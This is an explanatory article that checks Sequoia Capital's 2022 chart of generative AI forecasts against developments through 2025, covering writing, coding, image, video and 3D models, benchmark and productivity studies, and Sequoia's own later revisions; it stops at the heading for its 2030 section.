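# Sequoia's 2022 timeline for human-level generative AI and how it turned out

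## What the September 2022 essay forecast

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, code, images, sound or video, rather than sorting or analysing existing data. In September 2022, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, partners at the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, which argued that the technology would remake every industry that depends on original work. The essay includes a chart of what they expected from AI in text, code, images, and a combined category of video, 3D and games. Three of the chart's columns cover years that were then in the future, with the headings "2023?", "2025?" and "2030?". The first two of those years are now over, so readers can compare much of the chart with what happened.

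*Generative AI* (2023), a post on a personal blog, dates the essay to 19 September 2022 and lists its authors as Huang, Grady and GPT-3. GPT-3 was a large language model, a program that OpenAI had trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text a user gave it. According to the essay's postscript, GPT-3 “did not spit out the entire article”, but it helped with writer's block, produced whole sentences and paragraphs, and suggested uses for generative AI. Huang and Grady did not mark which sentences came from the model, so readers can't tell how much it wrote. ArnoldIT's *Sequoia on AI* (2023), which carries a notice that a human wrote it without any smart software, quoted the postscript as a “fascinating statement”.

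### The tools of the time

OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks after Sequoia Capital published the essay. At the time, many people encountered GPT-3 inside other products, such as the copywriting services Jasper and Copy.ai. Sequoia called the text models of the day “decently good at generic short/medium-form writing” and said that people mostly used them for first drafts.

GitHub Copilot suggested code as programmers typed. Huang and Grady wrote that it was producing nearly 40% of the code in projects where programmers had installed it. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022), a newsletter issue from 30 September, put the figure at 25% in some cases, counting only code that reached final projects. Neither number measures the code's quality or how much of it programmers had to fix.

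AI-generated images were the newest craze. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 could make photorealistic images despite a limited understanding of language, according to *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review for the creative industries. Stability AI had publicly released the code and weights of its own image model, Stable Diffusion, so that anyone could adapt it. A picture made with a third system, Midjourney, had just won an award at a local art show in Colorado and infuriated many artists. Workweek still called the tools “mostly toys”, though extremely powerful ones.

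Video lagged. The essay's first version survives in Huang and Grady (2022), in *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?*, a Chinese translation that the business site Huxiu ran on 28 September with the English text below it. There the authors called video and 3D models “further behind”, in a passage that Sequoia later changed, and expected the first foundation models for them within one to two years. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications.)

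### From bigger models to trillions of dollars

Huang and Grady divided the field's history into four waves. Before 2015, small models did analytical jobs, such as spotting fraud or predicting delivery times, but could not write or code at a human level. The second wave was a race to build larger models. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a language model design that takes much less time to train because it spreads its work over many processors at once. According to the essay, the computing power used for training grew a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. The third wave, from 2022, brought cheaper models and opened them to outside developers. The fourth, dated “now”, was to bring successful applications, much as the iPhone had made room for a handful of great mobile apps. The forces driving these changes were the same as those driving AI in general: “better models, more data,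 more compute”.

To show that bigger models reach human and then superhuman level, the essay cited tests of handwriting, speech and image recognition, reading comprehension and language understanding. Most of these are analytical tasks by the essay's own definition, and its main point is that creating things is different from analysing them. The evidence for creative work was thinner, consisting of GPT-3 demonstrations posted on Twitter, Copilot's share of code, and images that had gone viral. A reader could accept all the test results and still doubt that a model would soon write better than a novelist.

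Huang and Grady expected the models' drafts to improve, partly through scale and partly through user feedback, until people could use them as the final product. Each time a person keeps one output and throws away another, the choice becomes training data. A company can use that data to improve its model, which attracts more users, who make more choices. The chart shows the same progression from first draft to second draft to final draft.

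The essay also appealed to a "Large Model Moore's Law". Under the original Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the essay's version specifies neither the quantity that grows nor its doubling time. If the quantity were compute and it rose a millionfold in five years, it would double about twenty times, or once every three months. But The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) printed a graph by Sevilla and colleagues in which training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. The largest models since late 2015 sat 10 to 100 times above that trend, which still does not close the gap. Over the eight years from 2022 to 2030, a three-month doubling time multiplies compute about four billion times and a six-month one about 65,000 times. Neither figure gives a date at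 which a model writes better than a professional, because the essay has no rule for turning compute into quality.

The essay argues that generative AI could add trillions of dollars in economic value because billions of people do knowledge or creative work, and it can make them at least 10% more efficient or creative. For example, if one billion workers each produced $20,000 of value a year, a 10% gain would be worth $2 trillion a year. The essay gives no measurement to support the 10% figure. Paul Roetzer, who runs a training business for marketers, liked the simplicity of this argument but thought 10% was far too low. On Marketing AI Institute's *The Marketing AI Show Ep. 22* in October 2022, he called it “an insanely conservative assumption” and said that firms should plan for three to five times the productivity.

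The essay's investment case depended very little on AI surpassing anyone. The essay said that nobody needed a model capable of writing a Tolstoy novel, because models that drafted blog posts and logo prototypes were already useful. The investment case could therefore hold even if the forecasts in the chart's later columns were completely wrong.

### The chart

Sequoia Capital introduced the chart as a timeline of how the underlying models might progress and which applications would “become possible”. The chart is an image, and the table below paraphrases its three forward-looking columns. Each cell is one forecast.

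| Medium | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Writing for specialised fields gets good | Final drafts better than the average person's | Final drafts better than professional writers' |
| Code | More programming languages and more fields | A draft product from a text description | A final product from a text description, better than full-time developers' |
| Images | Mock-ups for product design and architecture | Final drafts for product design and architecture | Final drafts better than those of professional artists, designers and photographers |
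| Video, 3D and games | First drafts of videos and 3D files | Second drafts | Personalised films and games; an AI version of Roblox, the platform where users build and play each other's games |

The timeline's earlier columns cover the years before 2020, 2020 itself and 2022, and lead up to the forecasts. Text goes from spam filters and translation to basic copywriting and then to longer pieces. Code goes from completing one line to completing several. Images first appear in 2022, with art and logos, and video and 3D have at most first attempts by then. A colour key shows how ready the large models are: first attempts, almost there, or ready for general use.

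Text was years ahead of images in 2022, but the essay's table puts the point at which AI overtakes professionals in the same column for text, code and images.

### Why it is hard to score

Checking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. The chart has none. Its 2025 cell for text, for example, doesn't specify whether a final draft means an email or a legal contract, or whose judgment counts if ordinary readers prefer the machine's version and an editor prefers the human's. Nor does it specify whether the model gets one try or ten, and whether a person may choose the best. A blind comparison, in which judges rate human and AI work without knowing which is which, could settle such questions, but different test designs could give different answers, and the essay doesn't specify one. Some of the 2023 forecasts were too safe to be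 informative. AI was almost certain to handle more programming languages a year later, so being right about that is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The essay also gives no probabilities. A miss on the 2030 column would be a serious error if Huang and Grady had given it a 90% chance, but not if they had given it 20%. They qualified the forecasts only with the row of question marks and the sentence "2025 and beyond is just a guess." The 2023 column is the only future one they didn't call a guess, and it is the least ambitious.

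The dates are also imprecise. A column headed 2025 could mean the start or the end of that year. It could also mean the first time any laboratory manages the task, as “become possible” suggests, or the time when customers can rely on it, which can be years later and is closer to what the colour key measures.

The essay's text and chart give different timelines. The closing pages, written to “dream multiple decades out”, describe Pixar-style films made from a text prompt and “Roblox-like gaming experiences” that build rich worlds on request. The chart puts much the same things in 2030, eight years out. On games, the text adds that creating complex scenes from plain language is “probably a long way off”. A charitable reading is that the chart dates the first working versions, while the closing passage describes a world where they are part of daily life. The essay doesn't say this, however,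 so anyone who scores the chart's bottom right cell has to decide which of the two statements was the forecast.

### How bold it was in 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey report from June 2022, collected machine-learning researchers' dates for some comparable feats before Stable Diffusion was released. The respondents expected AI to write a history essay first, then Python code, then a New York Times bestseller, and then mathematical proofs. One table lists dates for the bestseller ranging from 2027 to 2088. Sequoia's 2030 falls near the early end of that range, although writing a bestseller is a different bar from writing better than professionals, many of whom never have one. The researchers also spread their milestones over decades, whereas Huang and Grady had AI overtaking professionals in text, code and images in the same year.

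The chart's forecasts were ordinary among people who built or sold the tools. The Decoder presented it alongside the views of David Holz, the head of Midjourney, who expected generative systems to produce content in real time at 30 frames per second in as little as two years and thought game consoles might generate entire worlds within ten. His near-term forecast was much bolder than the chart's, which had video only at second drafts in 2025. His date for game worlds was slightly later than Sequoia's, 2032 rather than 2030. Roetzer described talking to an architect about an addition to his house that spring, soon after first trying DALL·E 2, and wondering whether anyone would need the architect in five years, or “maybe three”. That would be between 2025 and 2027, close to the chart's date for finished architectural designs.

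### Sequoia's interest, and how the forecast spread

Like Holz, who was selling an image generator, Sequoia had a financial interest in generative AI. The firm had backed Apple, Google, YouTube and WhatsApp, and Huang and Grady wrote that it had “already made a number of investments” in the field. The essay ends with a call for founders and the two partners' email addresses. Workweek immediately read it as a call for startups: “They're literally requesting people start new AI companies.” Sequoia's interest doesn't make the dates wrong, but it does mean that Huang and Grady gained from an exciting chart whether or not it came true, and would have gained nothing from adding criteria and probabilities that could have shown they were wrong.

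Huxiu published a Chinese translation nine days after the blog's date for the original. Its headline was a question about whether AI creation was a trillion-dollar business. The translation left out the call for founders and presented the "guess" about 2025 and beyond as estimated times. NVIDIA's *Sequoia Capital's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI* records that Huang and Grady later discussed the essay on a podcast. The discussion on Roetzer's show covered the trillions and the coming applications but not the chart.

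The Decoder reprinted the chart on 3 October 2022 and wrote in the caption that Sequoia expected AI to take over most human work in text, code and images by 2030, or "comprehensively complement" it. The chart's 2030 cells for those three media compare the quality of finished work and do not mention jobs. Someone who read only the caption would therefore test the forecast against employment figures instead of comparing a machine's work with a professional's.

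## The first year and Sequoia's own corrections, 2022–2023

Huang and Grady originally expected the first foundation models for video and 3D within one to two years, as Huxiu's copy of 28 September 2022 shows. Sequoia later rewrote that forecast. In the version of *Generative AI* now on its website, these models are “coming up the curve quickly” and research groups are releasing them “as we speak”. The page has no note of the change, so a reader today could credit Huang and Grady with spotting a development that they had expected later.

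The date of the edit is uncertain. Workweek quoted the essay on 30 September and The Decoder on 3 October, but neither quoted this passage. The page also has an invitation for startups to apply to a Sequoia programme for “Fall ’23”, so someone changed the page in 2023, though not necessarily the sentence about video. The words “as we speak” would fit the first week of October 2022, when several such models had just appeared, but also most of the following year.

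### The first text-to-video and text-to-3D models

Video lagged behind images partly because researchers had far fewer captioned examples to train on. *Phenaki* (Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues, 2022) compares image datasets of billions of captioned pictures with WebVid, a video dataset of about 10 million clips. Most of the new video systems therefore learned what they could from images.

Meta's researchers posted *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) on 29 September, the day after Huxiu's copy. *Make-A-Video* trained a model to learn what things look like from captioned pictures, and how they move from videos without captions. The model drew 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. A second network filled in the frames between them, for a total of 76, and others enlarged the result to as much as 768 by 768 pixels. At 24 frames per second, the cinema standard, that is about three seconds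 of video. Because the videos had no captions, the model could not learn descriptions that depend on seeing the motion, such as whether a person is waving from left to right or right to left. Singer and colleagues left longer videos with several scenes to future work.

Google had two video models by early October. It designed one of them, Imagen Video, for sharpness, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, presents it as the step from modest resolution to high definition. The system was a chain of seven models. According to *Dreamix* (2023), the first made a five-second clip of only 16 frames, each 24 by 40 pixels, then three models added pixels and three added frames. *State of the Art on Diffusion Models for Visual Computing* (2023) gives the system's size as 11 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training.

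Phenaki, which Google's researchers posted on 5 October, could produce videos that lasted minutes, though it trained on clips of 1.4 seconds. It did this by repeatedly continuing from the last frames it had made. The user could change the prompt along the way. In one example, a teddy bear swims in the ocean at San Francisco, dives, and finally morphs into a panda. *A Survey of AI Text-to-Image and AI Text-to-Video Generators* (2023) describes Phenaki as limited to simple actions and lacking fine detail. No system yet combined Imagen Video's sharpness with Phenaki's length, and neither was available to the public.

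*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022), also from 29 September, showed how to generate 3D objects from captions without 3D training data. Its program starts with a random 3D scene and renders it from a random angle. An image model then computes how that picture would have to change to fit the user's caption better, and the program adjusts the scene to match. After 15,000 rounds, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips, the scene contains an object that users can view from any side. A simplified version gave a bulldog several faces, a problem the team reduced by adding words such as "back view" to the caption. The finished objects lacked fine detail because the image model worked with pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels.

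### Whether the forecast had already come true

Two video models from the spring of 2022 are hard to reconcile with the essay's original wording, because they predate the essay. In April, *Video Diffusion Models* (Ho, Salimans and colleagues, 2022) presented the first text-to-video results from a diffusion model, a type of network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The system made videos of 16 frames at 64 by 64 pixels and could extend them to 64 frames at 128 by 128. It was a research demonstration, and the researchers called the results “promising”.

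CogVideo, which Chinese researchers released in May, has a better claim to be a foundation model. *FETV* (2023) reports that CogVideo had 9.4 billion parameters, 6 billion of them from an existing image model, and that it trained on 5.4 million captioned videos. Anyone with a large enough graphics card could run it, and Singer and colleagues knew of no other public model that made video from arbitrary text. But it was crude. In a blind comparison that Singer and colleagues ran on 300 prompts, about 77% of raters preferred the quality of Make-A-Video's clips over CogVideo's.

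The forecast for video was already out of date when Huang and Grady published it, if a foundation model only has to be large and trained on broad data. But the term also implies that developers build applications on the model, and hardly anyone would have built a product on CogVideo. By that stricter standard, the first good candidate is Gen-2, a video generator that the startup Runway opened to the public in June 2023, about nine months after the essay. One to two years was then a little too slow but close, and the sentence Sequoia deleted was a better forecast than the one that replaced it.

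### The 2023 column

All four forecasts in the chart's 2023 column came true by the end of that year, although some were very modest.

Sequoia's forecast for writing in specialised fields is the hardest to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. It reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI Is Exploding. These Are The Most Important Trends To Know* cited Harvey, a startup that used GPT-4 for “associate level legal work” at law firms. Sequoia invested in Harvey that year and offered no test results for the claim. In June a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. AI writing for lawyers had become good, as Sequoia forecast in its chart, but it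 was not yet reliable. In its 2022 essay, Sequoia had also expected the improvement to come from tuning models for particular fields, but much of it came from GPT-4, a general model.

Sequoia's forecast that AI would write code in more languages and for more fields was always likely to come true. ChatGPT could write at least passable code in most popular programming languages, for anything from websites to statistics.

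For images, the chart's 2023 forecast was mock-ups for product design and architecture. The essay said that detailed renderings from rough sketches were “already a reality”, so this forecast partly described 2022. Midjourney's version 5, from March 2023, made pictures that many people took for photographs. Later that year, users could also extend a picture sideways or repaint part of it, which is useful when clients ask for changes to a mock-up. Pictures of a house don't provide a floor plan or measurements, but the 2023 forecast didn't include those.

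Gen-2 met the forecast of first drafts for video, with silent clips of about four seconds. The same forecast for 3D came true before 2023 began. In November 2022, *Magic3D* (2022) described a method that makes a coarse object, much as DreamFusion does, and then refines it with a higher-resolution image model. The output is a textured mesh, a surface made of small polygons, which is the usual format for objects in games and animation. An artist could open it in ordinary 3D software and fix it, like a first draft.

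### What Sequoia said it got wrong

In Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two*, published in September 2023, the two partners listed five things they had got wrong in their earlier essay and five they had got right. The first error was about speed. They wrote that a year earlier they had expected to wait “nearly a decade” for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality videos and natural-sounding speech, but the future had “arrived at warp speed”.

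The chart supports only part of that recollection. It put personalised films in 2030, eight years after the essay, which is fair to call nearly a decade. But it also put code better than a full-time developer's in 2030, and a draft product from a text description in 2025. An intern is less skilled than a full-time developer, so by the chart's schedule intern-level code should have come well before 2030. The chart has no row for speech. The 2022 essay discussed speech in a separate paragraph, which said that the bar for film and podcasts was “quite high” but gave no date. The 2023 review therefore made the original forecast for code look more cautious than it was, and the year's progress in code more surprising.

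The other errors were about business. Huang and Grady had not foreseen that a shortage of Nvidia's chips would hold companies back more than a shortage of customers. They had expected some firms to build models and others to build applications, but the most successful products came from companies that did both. Google and Adobe also responded faster than Huang and Grady had expected, leaving startups less room to compete.

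The last error matters more for the chart. Sequoia now thought the advantage a company gets from its users' data was on "shaky ground", because the next generation of foundation models might wipe it out. If so, a startup's drafts would improve mainly when a large laboratory released a better model, and its own users' choices would matter much less than Sequoia had assumed in the essay.

The list of what Sequoia got right includes the popularity of ChatGPT, the importance of outside developers and the fights over copyright. Neither list covers the chart's individual cells.

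### Code, film and speech in late 2023

Sequoia based its "warp speed" claim on a quick listen to TikTok voices from ElevenLabs, a speech company, and on Runway's AI film festival. This evidence is strongest for speech, because a listener can judge a short clip directly and many of ElevenLabs' voices did sound human. But people choose which clips to post, and a voice that sounds human for 20 seconds may not sound human for a whole audiobook.

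A film festival is weaker evidence for Hollywood-quality video. Film-makers choose and edit their best shots, and the organisers then pick the best films. The result shows what skilled people can make with AI tools, which is much less than a model producing such a film by itself. Runway also had an interest in showing off its product. Sequoia also cited the use of Runway's tools by the Oscar-winning team behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, but that film premiered in March 2022, before any of the video models described above, so its makers can only have used Runway for editing and effects. As late as October 2025, Moore (2025) took clips of 10 to 15 seconds as the norm in *There is no god tier video model but there is something better*.

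The passage gave no evidence about code. Elsewhere, the review credited GitHub Copilot with making programmers 55% more efficient. That figure matches the result of a GitHub experiment that covered one short task, writing a simple web server, with a human in charge throughout.

A month later, in October 2023, researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published a harder test called SWE-bench. It consists of 2,294 real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem's description and parts of the project's code, and must write a fix. The project's automated tests then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems, or about 5% when the researchers gave it the files that needed changing.

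The test was somewhat harsh. An intern can run the code, read the error message and try again, while these models had to write the whole change without running anything. Scores rose steeply once developers built systems that could run code and retry, but those systems came later, and Sequoia claimed in September 2023 that the future had already arrived. In 2022, Copilot could already complete functions that a programmer had begun, as the original essay said. One could defend the claim by setting the bar for an intern that low, but then it would be strange for Sequoia to have expected it to take nearly a decade. Of the three predictions that Sequoia said had come true early, it had a good case only for the one about speech.

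But Sequoia Capital also published figures showing low daily use of generative AI apps. On a typical day, the median app attracted 14% of the people who used it at least once that month, compared with 60–65% for the best consumer companies and 85% for WhatsApp. Huang and Grady concluded that users were “not finding enough value” to come back every day, and called proving value the industry's biggest problem. They made an exception for companion chatbots such as Character.AI, whose users spent an average of two hours a day in the app.

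Daily use is a rough measure of quality. An architect may need a mock-up only once a month and still find the tool excellent, and the median gives a flimsy app the same weight as ChatGPT. Startups in the field also had more than $1 billion in combined revenue, so some customers thought the products were worth paying for. Still, a tool that could do an intern's work would be useful on most working days, and few of the apps were used that often.

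## The 2025 forecasts and when they were met

AI met the chart's 2025 forecast for text about two years early and its forecasts for code and video around the end of 2024. It met the forecast for images during 2025, if a "final draft" in architecture means a picture to show a client rather than drawings to build from. The chart has no criteria for when a forecast is met, so each date depends on a criterion chosen afterwards, and stricter criteria would make some of the dates later.

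### Text: better than the average person

A fair criterion for text is that readers in a blind comparison prefer an AI's unedited writing to an ordinary adult's on the short pieces most adults write.

Steffen Herbold and colleagues ran a test close to this one in 2023. They took essays on 90 topics from a website where secondary-school students post their work for feedback. ChatGPT then wrote about the same topics twice, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, given only the topic and a length of about 200 words. A group of 111 teachers graded the essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, such as logic and vocabulary. The students' essays averaged 3.69, GPT-3.5's 4.36 and GPT-4's 4.68.

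The gap was widest for command of the language, but many of the students were probably writing in a second language, so they were easier to outperform than the average adult. The topics also called for opinions more than facts, so the study barely tested ChatGPT's tendency to make facts up.

In early 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated workers, including managers, consultants and data analysts, short writing tasks from their own fields, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. Those people finished about 40% faster, and graders from the same fields, who didn't know who had used AI, scored their work about 18% higher. The study tested people using AI rather than AI alone, but 68% of the ChatGPT users said they had handed in its first answer unedited. The forecast had therefore come true for everyday writing by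 early 2023.

It is less clear whether the forecast was met for fiction, because the answer depends on who judges the stories. Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues (2024) compared five-sentence stories by 60 language models and 60 people. Ordinary readers rated the models' stories as more creative, while experts tended to prefer those written by people.

### Code: a draft product from a description

In *Generative AI*, Huang and Grady hoped that AI would open up coding to consumers, and wrote that “learning to prompt may become the ultimate high-level programming language”. The criterion should therefore be that someone who can't program can describe an app in plain language and get one that runs, even if it has bugs.

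When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, its president photographed a notebook sketch of a joke website, and the model turned it into a working page. One page with a few buttons is hardly a product, but in the autumn of 2024 several companies, including Replit, StackBlitz and the Swedish startup Lovable, began selling tools that built whole web apps from a description, so the forecast came true a few months before 2025 began.

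A Lovable user might ask for a booking site for a dog groomer. A language model writes the code for the pages, and Lovable runs it and shows the result next to the chat. If the app has to store customers' details, Lovable connects it to a database. When something breaks, the error message goes back to the model, which rewrites the faulty part. The user asks for changes in the same chat and never has to look at the code.

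Programmers got a more powerful version of the same loop. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision). It searches the programmer's files for the relevant code, edits it, runs the project's tests, reads the results and tries again.

TrueBridge Capital's *AI moves from experimentation to execution* lists Lovable and StackBlitz among the startups that passed $10 million in annual recurring revenue within 18 months. That revenue shows demand for the tools but is weak evidence that the apps made with them were good. In spring 2025, an engineer and a colleague at Replit, which competes with Lovable, scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 exposed users' data to anyone who looked. Flaws like these fit Sequoia's description of the products it forecast for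 2025 as "draft" versions.

#### What the coding tests measured

The best-known measure of progress in 2025 was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench, the test on which the best model solved about 2% in 2023. Professional developers had checked problems from SWE-bench and removed those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. Anthropic's best released model solved 49% of the 500 at the start of 2025, 62% in February, 73% in May and 81% in November.

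These scores are only indirect evidence for the chart's forecasts. Every problem is a repair to an established Python project rather than a new product, and the developers who checked the problems thought about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The problems and their fixes were also public, so the answers could have been in a model's training data.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a very different result when they timed developers at work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway on software they already maintained. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's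 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without it.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

The setting was about as hard for AI as ordinary software work gets. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Someone who asks Lovable for a first version of an app has no existing code to break and no expertise for the AI to match. So the trial isn't evidence against the 2025 forecast, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

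Other experiments had found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In the GitHub experiment behind Sequoia's figure of 55%, developers wrote a simple web server. Becker and colleagues pointed out that this task probably resembles a lot of the code that models train on. A task that researchers set for everyone also differs from one that a developer picks in a project they know very well.

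METR ran another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Coding agents had spread by then, which made the experiment unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

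The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made their hours hard to count. METR called the data unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, but it couldn't account for the tasks that were never submitted.

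### Images: final drafts for design and architecture

An architect's final drafts can include both pictures for a client pitch and permit drawings. Notable Capital, a venture firm, says a pitch picture takes an hour to revise, while a mistake in permit drawings can cause months of delay. Huang and Grady imagined AI design reaching all the way to manufacturing, but only once 3D models became available. A fair criterion for the images row is a picture of a product or building that a professional can present as finished, without redrawing it.

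By 2025, image models could produce realistic pictures, but a designer also needs the label on a bottle to be readable, and needs to change the colour of a chair without getting a different chair. Earlier models garbled lettering, and asking for one change often altered the whole picture.

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. It was part of GPT-4o, which also handled the conversation, so it could use what the user had already said and uploaded. It wrote legible text and could revise a picture over several requests. Burkay Gur, a founder of fal, which sells access to hundreds of image and video models, said on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *The Rise of Generative Media* that people began choosing OpenAI's model for jobs with a lot of text.

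Google's Nano Banana followed in August. Its main advantage was that a user could move a person or product into a new scene and still recognise it. In November Google released Nano Banana Pro, which was better at longer text and could combine up to 14 pictures. The developer who blogs as minimaxir (2025) tested the first version on prompts with what he called “a comical amount of constraints” and found that it could follow instructions that most other models, including ChatGPT's at the time, could not, though he complained that the Pro version was too good.

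Gur said that photorealism was “kind of cracked” and that nobody cared about it any more. He sells image generation, but people with less of a stake in it had a similar impression. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, the historian cblevins put a ChatGPT picture of Abraham Lincoln next to two real photographs and asked readers how much they would bet on spotting the fake.

There is less evidence that AI can produce finished work than that it can make good pictures. The clothing brand Guess ran an advertisement with an AI-generated model in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue*, so at least one large client accepted such images as final, though in advertising the picture itself is the product. Salesforce reported that AI saved corporate design teams roughly 15–20% of their time on projects. The teams found it useful for early wireframes (rough layouts of an app's screens) but warned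 that polished output could still get the fundamentals wrong, so their work shifted from making things to checking them.

The American Institute of Architects published guidance in October 2025 that treats AI as a design support tool. Architects remain accountable for every drawing and decision, according to the summary in NYIT's teaching module *Part I* (2026). An AI's permit drawings are therefore a draft until an architect has checked them. This rule doesn't show that the drawings are bad, since architects are also accountable for what their junior staff draw.

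The forecast was met in 2025, most plausibly in March, by the presentation standard, but it was still unmet at the end of the year if it meant everything an architect or product designer delivers.

### Video and 3D: second drafts

“Second draft” is the vaguest forecast in the column. In 2023, the first drafts were Gen-2's silent clips of about four seconds. A second draft should be clearly longer and steadier, and its maker should be able to direct and revise it, though an editor may still need to hide its mistakes.

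OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with realistic clips of up to a minute. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* judged it better than other video models, but based on clips that OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI admitted that a person in a Sora video might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark. Paying customers got access in December 2024 and could make clips of up to 20 seconds, lay out a clip's events in order, and replace parts of it. That release was the first to meet the criterion, just before 2025 began.

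Video models gained sound in 2025. Google's Veo 3, released in May, produced eight-second clips with dialogue and background noise. OpenAI's Sora 2 added sound in September, along with more believable physics. For example, a missed basketball shot now bounced off the backboard instead of jumping into the hoop. OpenAI said the model still made plenty of mistakes. Gorkem Yurtseven, another of fal's founders, said on the podcast that Veo 3 and Sora were the only models with sound.

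Clips had improved since the first Sora preview, but they had also become shorter, partly because longer videos take much more computation. Yurtseven estimated that a picture takes about 100 times as much computation as a short chatbot answer, and a five-second video about 100 times as much as a picture. His colleague Batuhan Taskaya explained that a video model may handle a clip as 100,000 small pieces. It cleans up all the pieces together about 50 times, and each time it compares every piece with all the others. A clip twice as long therefore needs about four times as many comparisons.

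Film-makers therefore worked in short shots. Sonya Huang, who hosted the episode, described a common method in which people settle on a look with an image model, use it to generate a storyboard, and have a video model fill in the movement between the pictures. She compared this to how Pixar works. Changing one element can mean regenerating everything after it, which Yurtseven said could cost $1,000 each time. According to *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, advertisements such as Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas commercial use very short shots so that viewers are less likely to notice faults like unnatural fingers.

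All of this fits a second draft well, so the chart's forecast was on time. David Holz made a bolder forecast in 2022, that real-time video might be as little as two years away. Taskaya, speaking after the release of Sora 2, said that live video at 24 frames per second had emerged only in the previous couple of months, so Holz's most optimistic date was about a year too early.

3D generation improved similarly with less attention, and its output in 2025 could also reasonably be called a second draft. In January the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan3D 2.0, which builds an object's shape first and then paints its surface, in far finer detail than the 2022 systems could. But the polygons in such objects were often too disorderly for animation, and artists had to rebuild them before a character could bend its arm.

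### Sequoia turns to reasoning

While video models were improving, Sequoia wrote mostly about other subjects. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1*, which Machine Learning Times' *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) dates to 9 October 2024, is named after OpenAI's o1 model, released the month before. Huang and Grady credited o1 as a co-author, as they had GPT-3 in 2022. They didn't discuss image or video models.

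Their subject was reasoning. Earlier language models answered at once, whereas o1 first worked through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps. OpenAI had found that o1's answers improved when it spent more time on them. Time spent reasoning was thus a third source of progress, in addition to the larger models and user feedback that Huang and Grady had expected in 2022. They asked whether a model that could think for days or decades would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

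They also explained why reasoning would help some media more than others. They compared o1 to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo looked ahead through many possible continuations, scored each one and played the best. This method depends on a reliable score. A program can play a game of Go to the end to see who wins, and it can run code to see whether it works. But, as Sequoia Capital asked, “how do you score the first draft of an essay?” That was why o1 was strong in code, maths and science and weaker in open-ended writing.

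The chart showed AI overtaking professionals at text and code in the same year. This argument implies that it should happen first in code, because a model can check its own code. Huang and Grady did not connect the argument to their old forecast or change any of its dates.

Sequoia had grown more optimistic about code by its conference in May 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), Huang said that coding had reached “screaming product-market fit”, meaning that customers badly wanted what companies were selling. She also reported that user retention in generative AI apps, Sequoia's main worry in 2023, had improved. The developers in METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, were also convinced that AI was making them faster.

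Sequoia returned to the subject of generated media in late 2025, when it led an investment round in fal. It wrote in *Partnering with fal* that the best video and image models "have crossed the uncanny valley", the range where an artificial person looks almost real and is unsettling as a result. This was often true of short clips, but the announcement included no test, and Sequoia had just bought a share of a company that earns more when people generate more video.

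The founders of fal were more restrained than their new investor. Yurtseven said that people in education had hardly used AI video yet and were waiting for better quality and predictability. Asked about the same market, Gur called the quality of the current models “relatively so much worse than what it can be”.

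## The 2030 forecasts as they stand in December 2026

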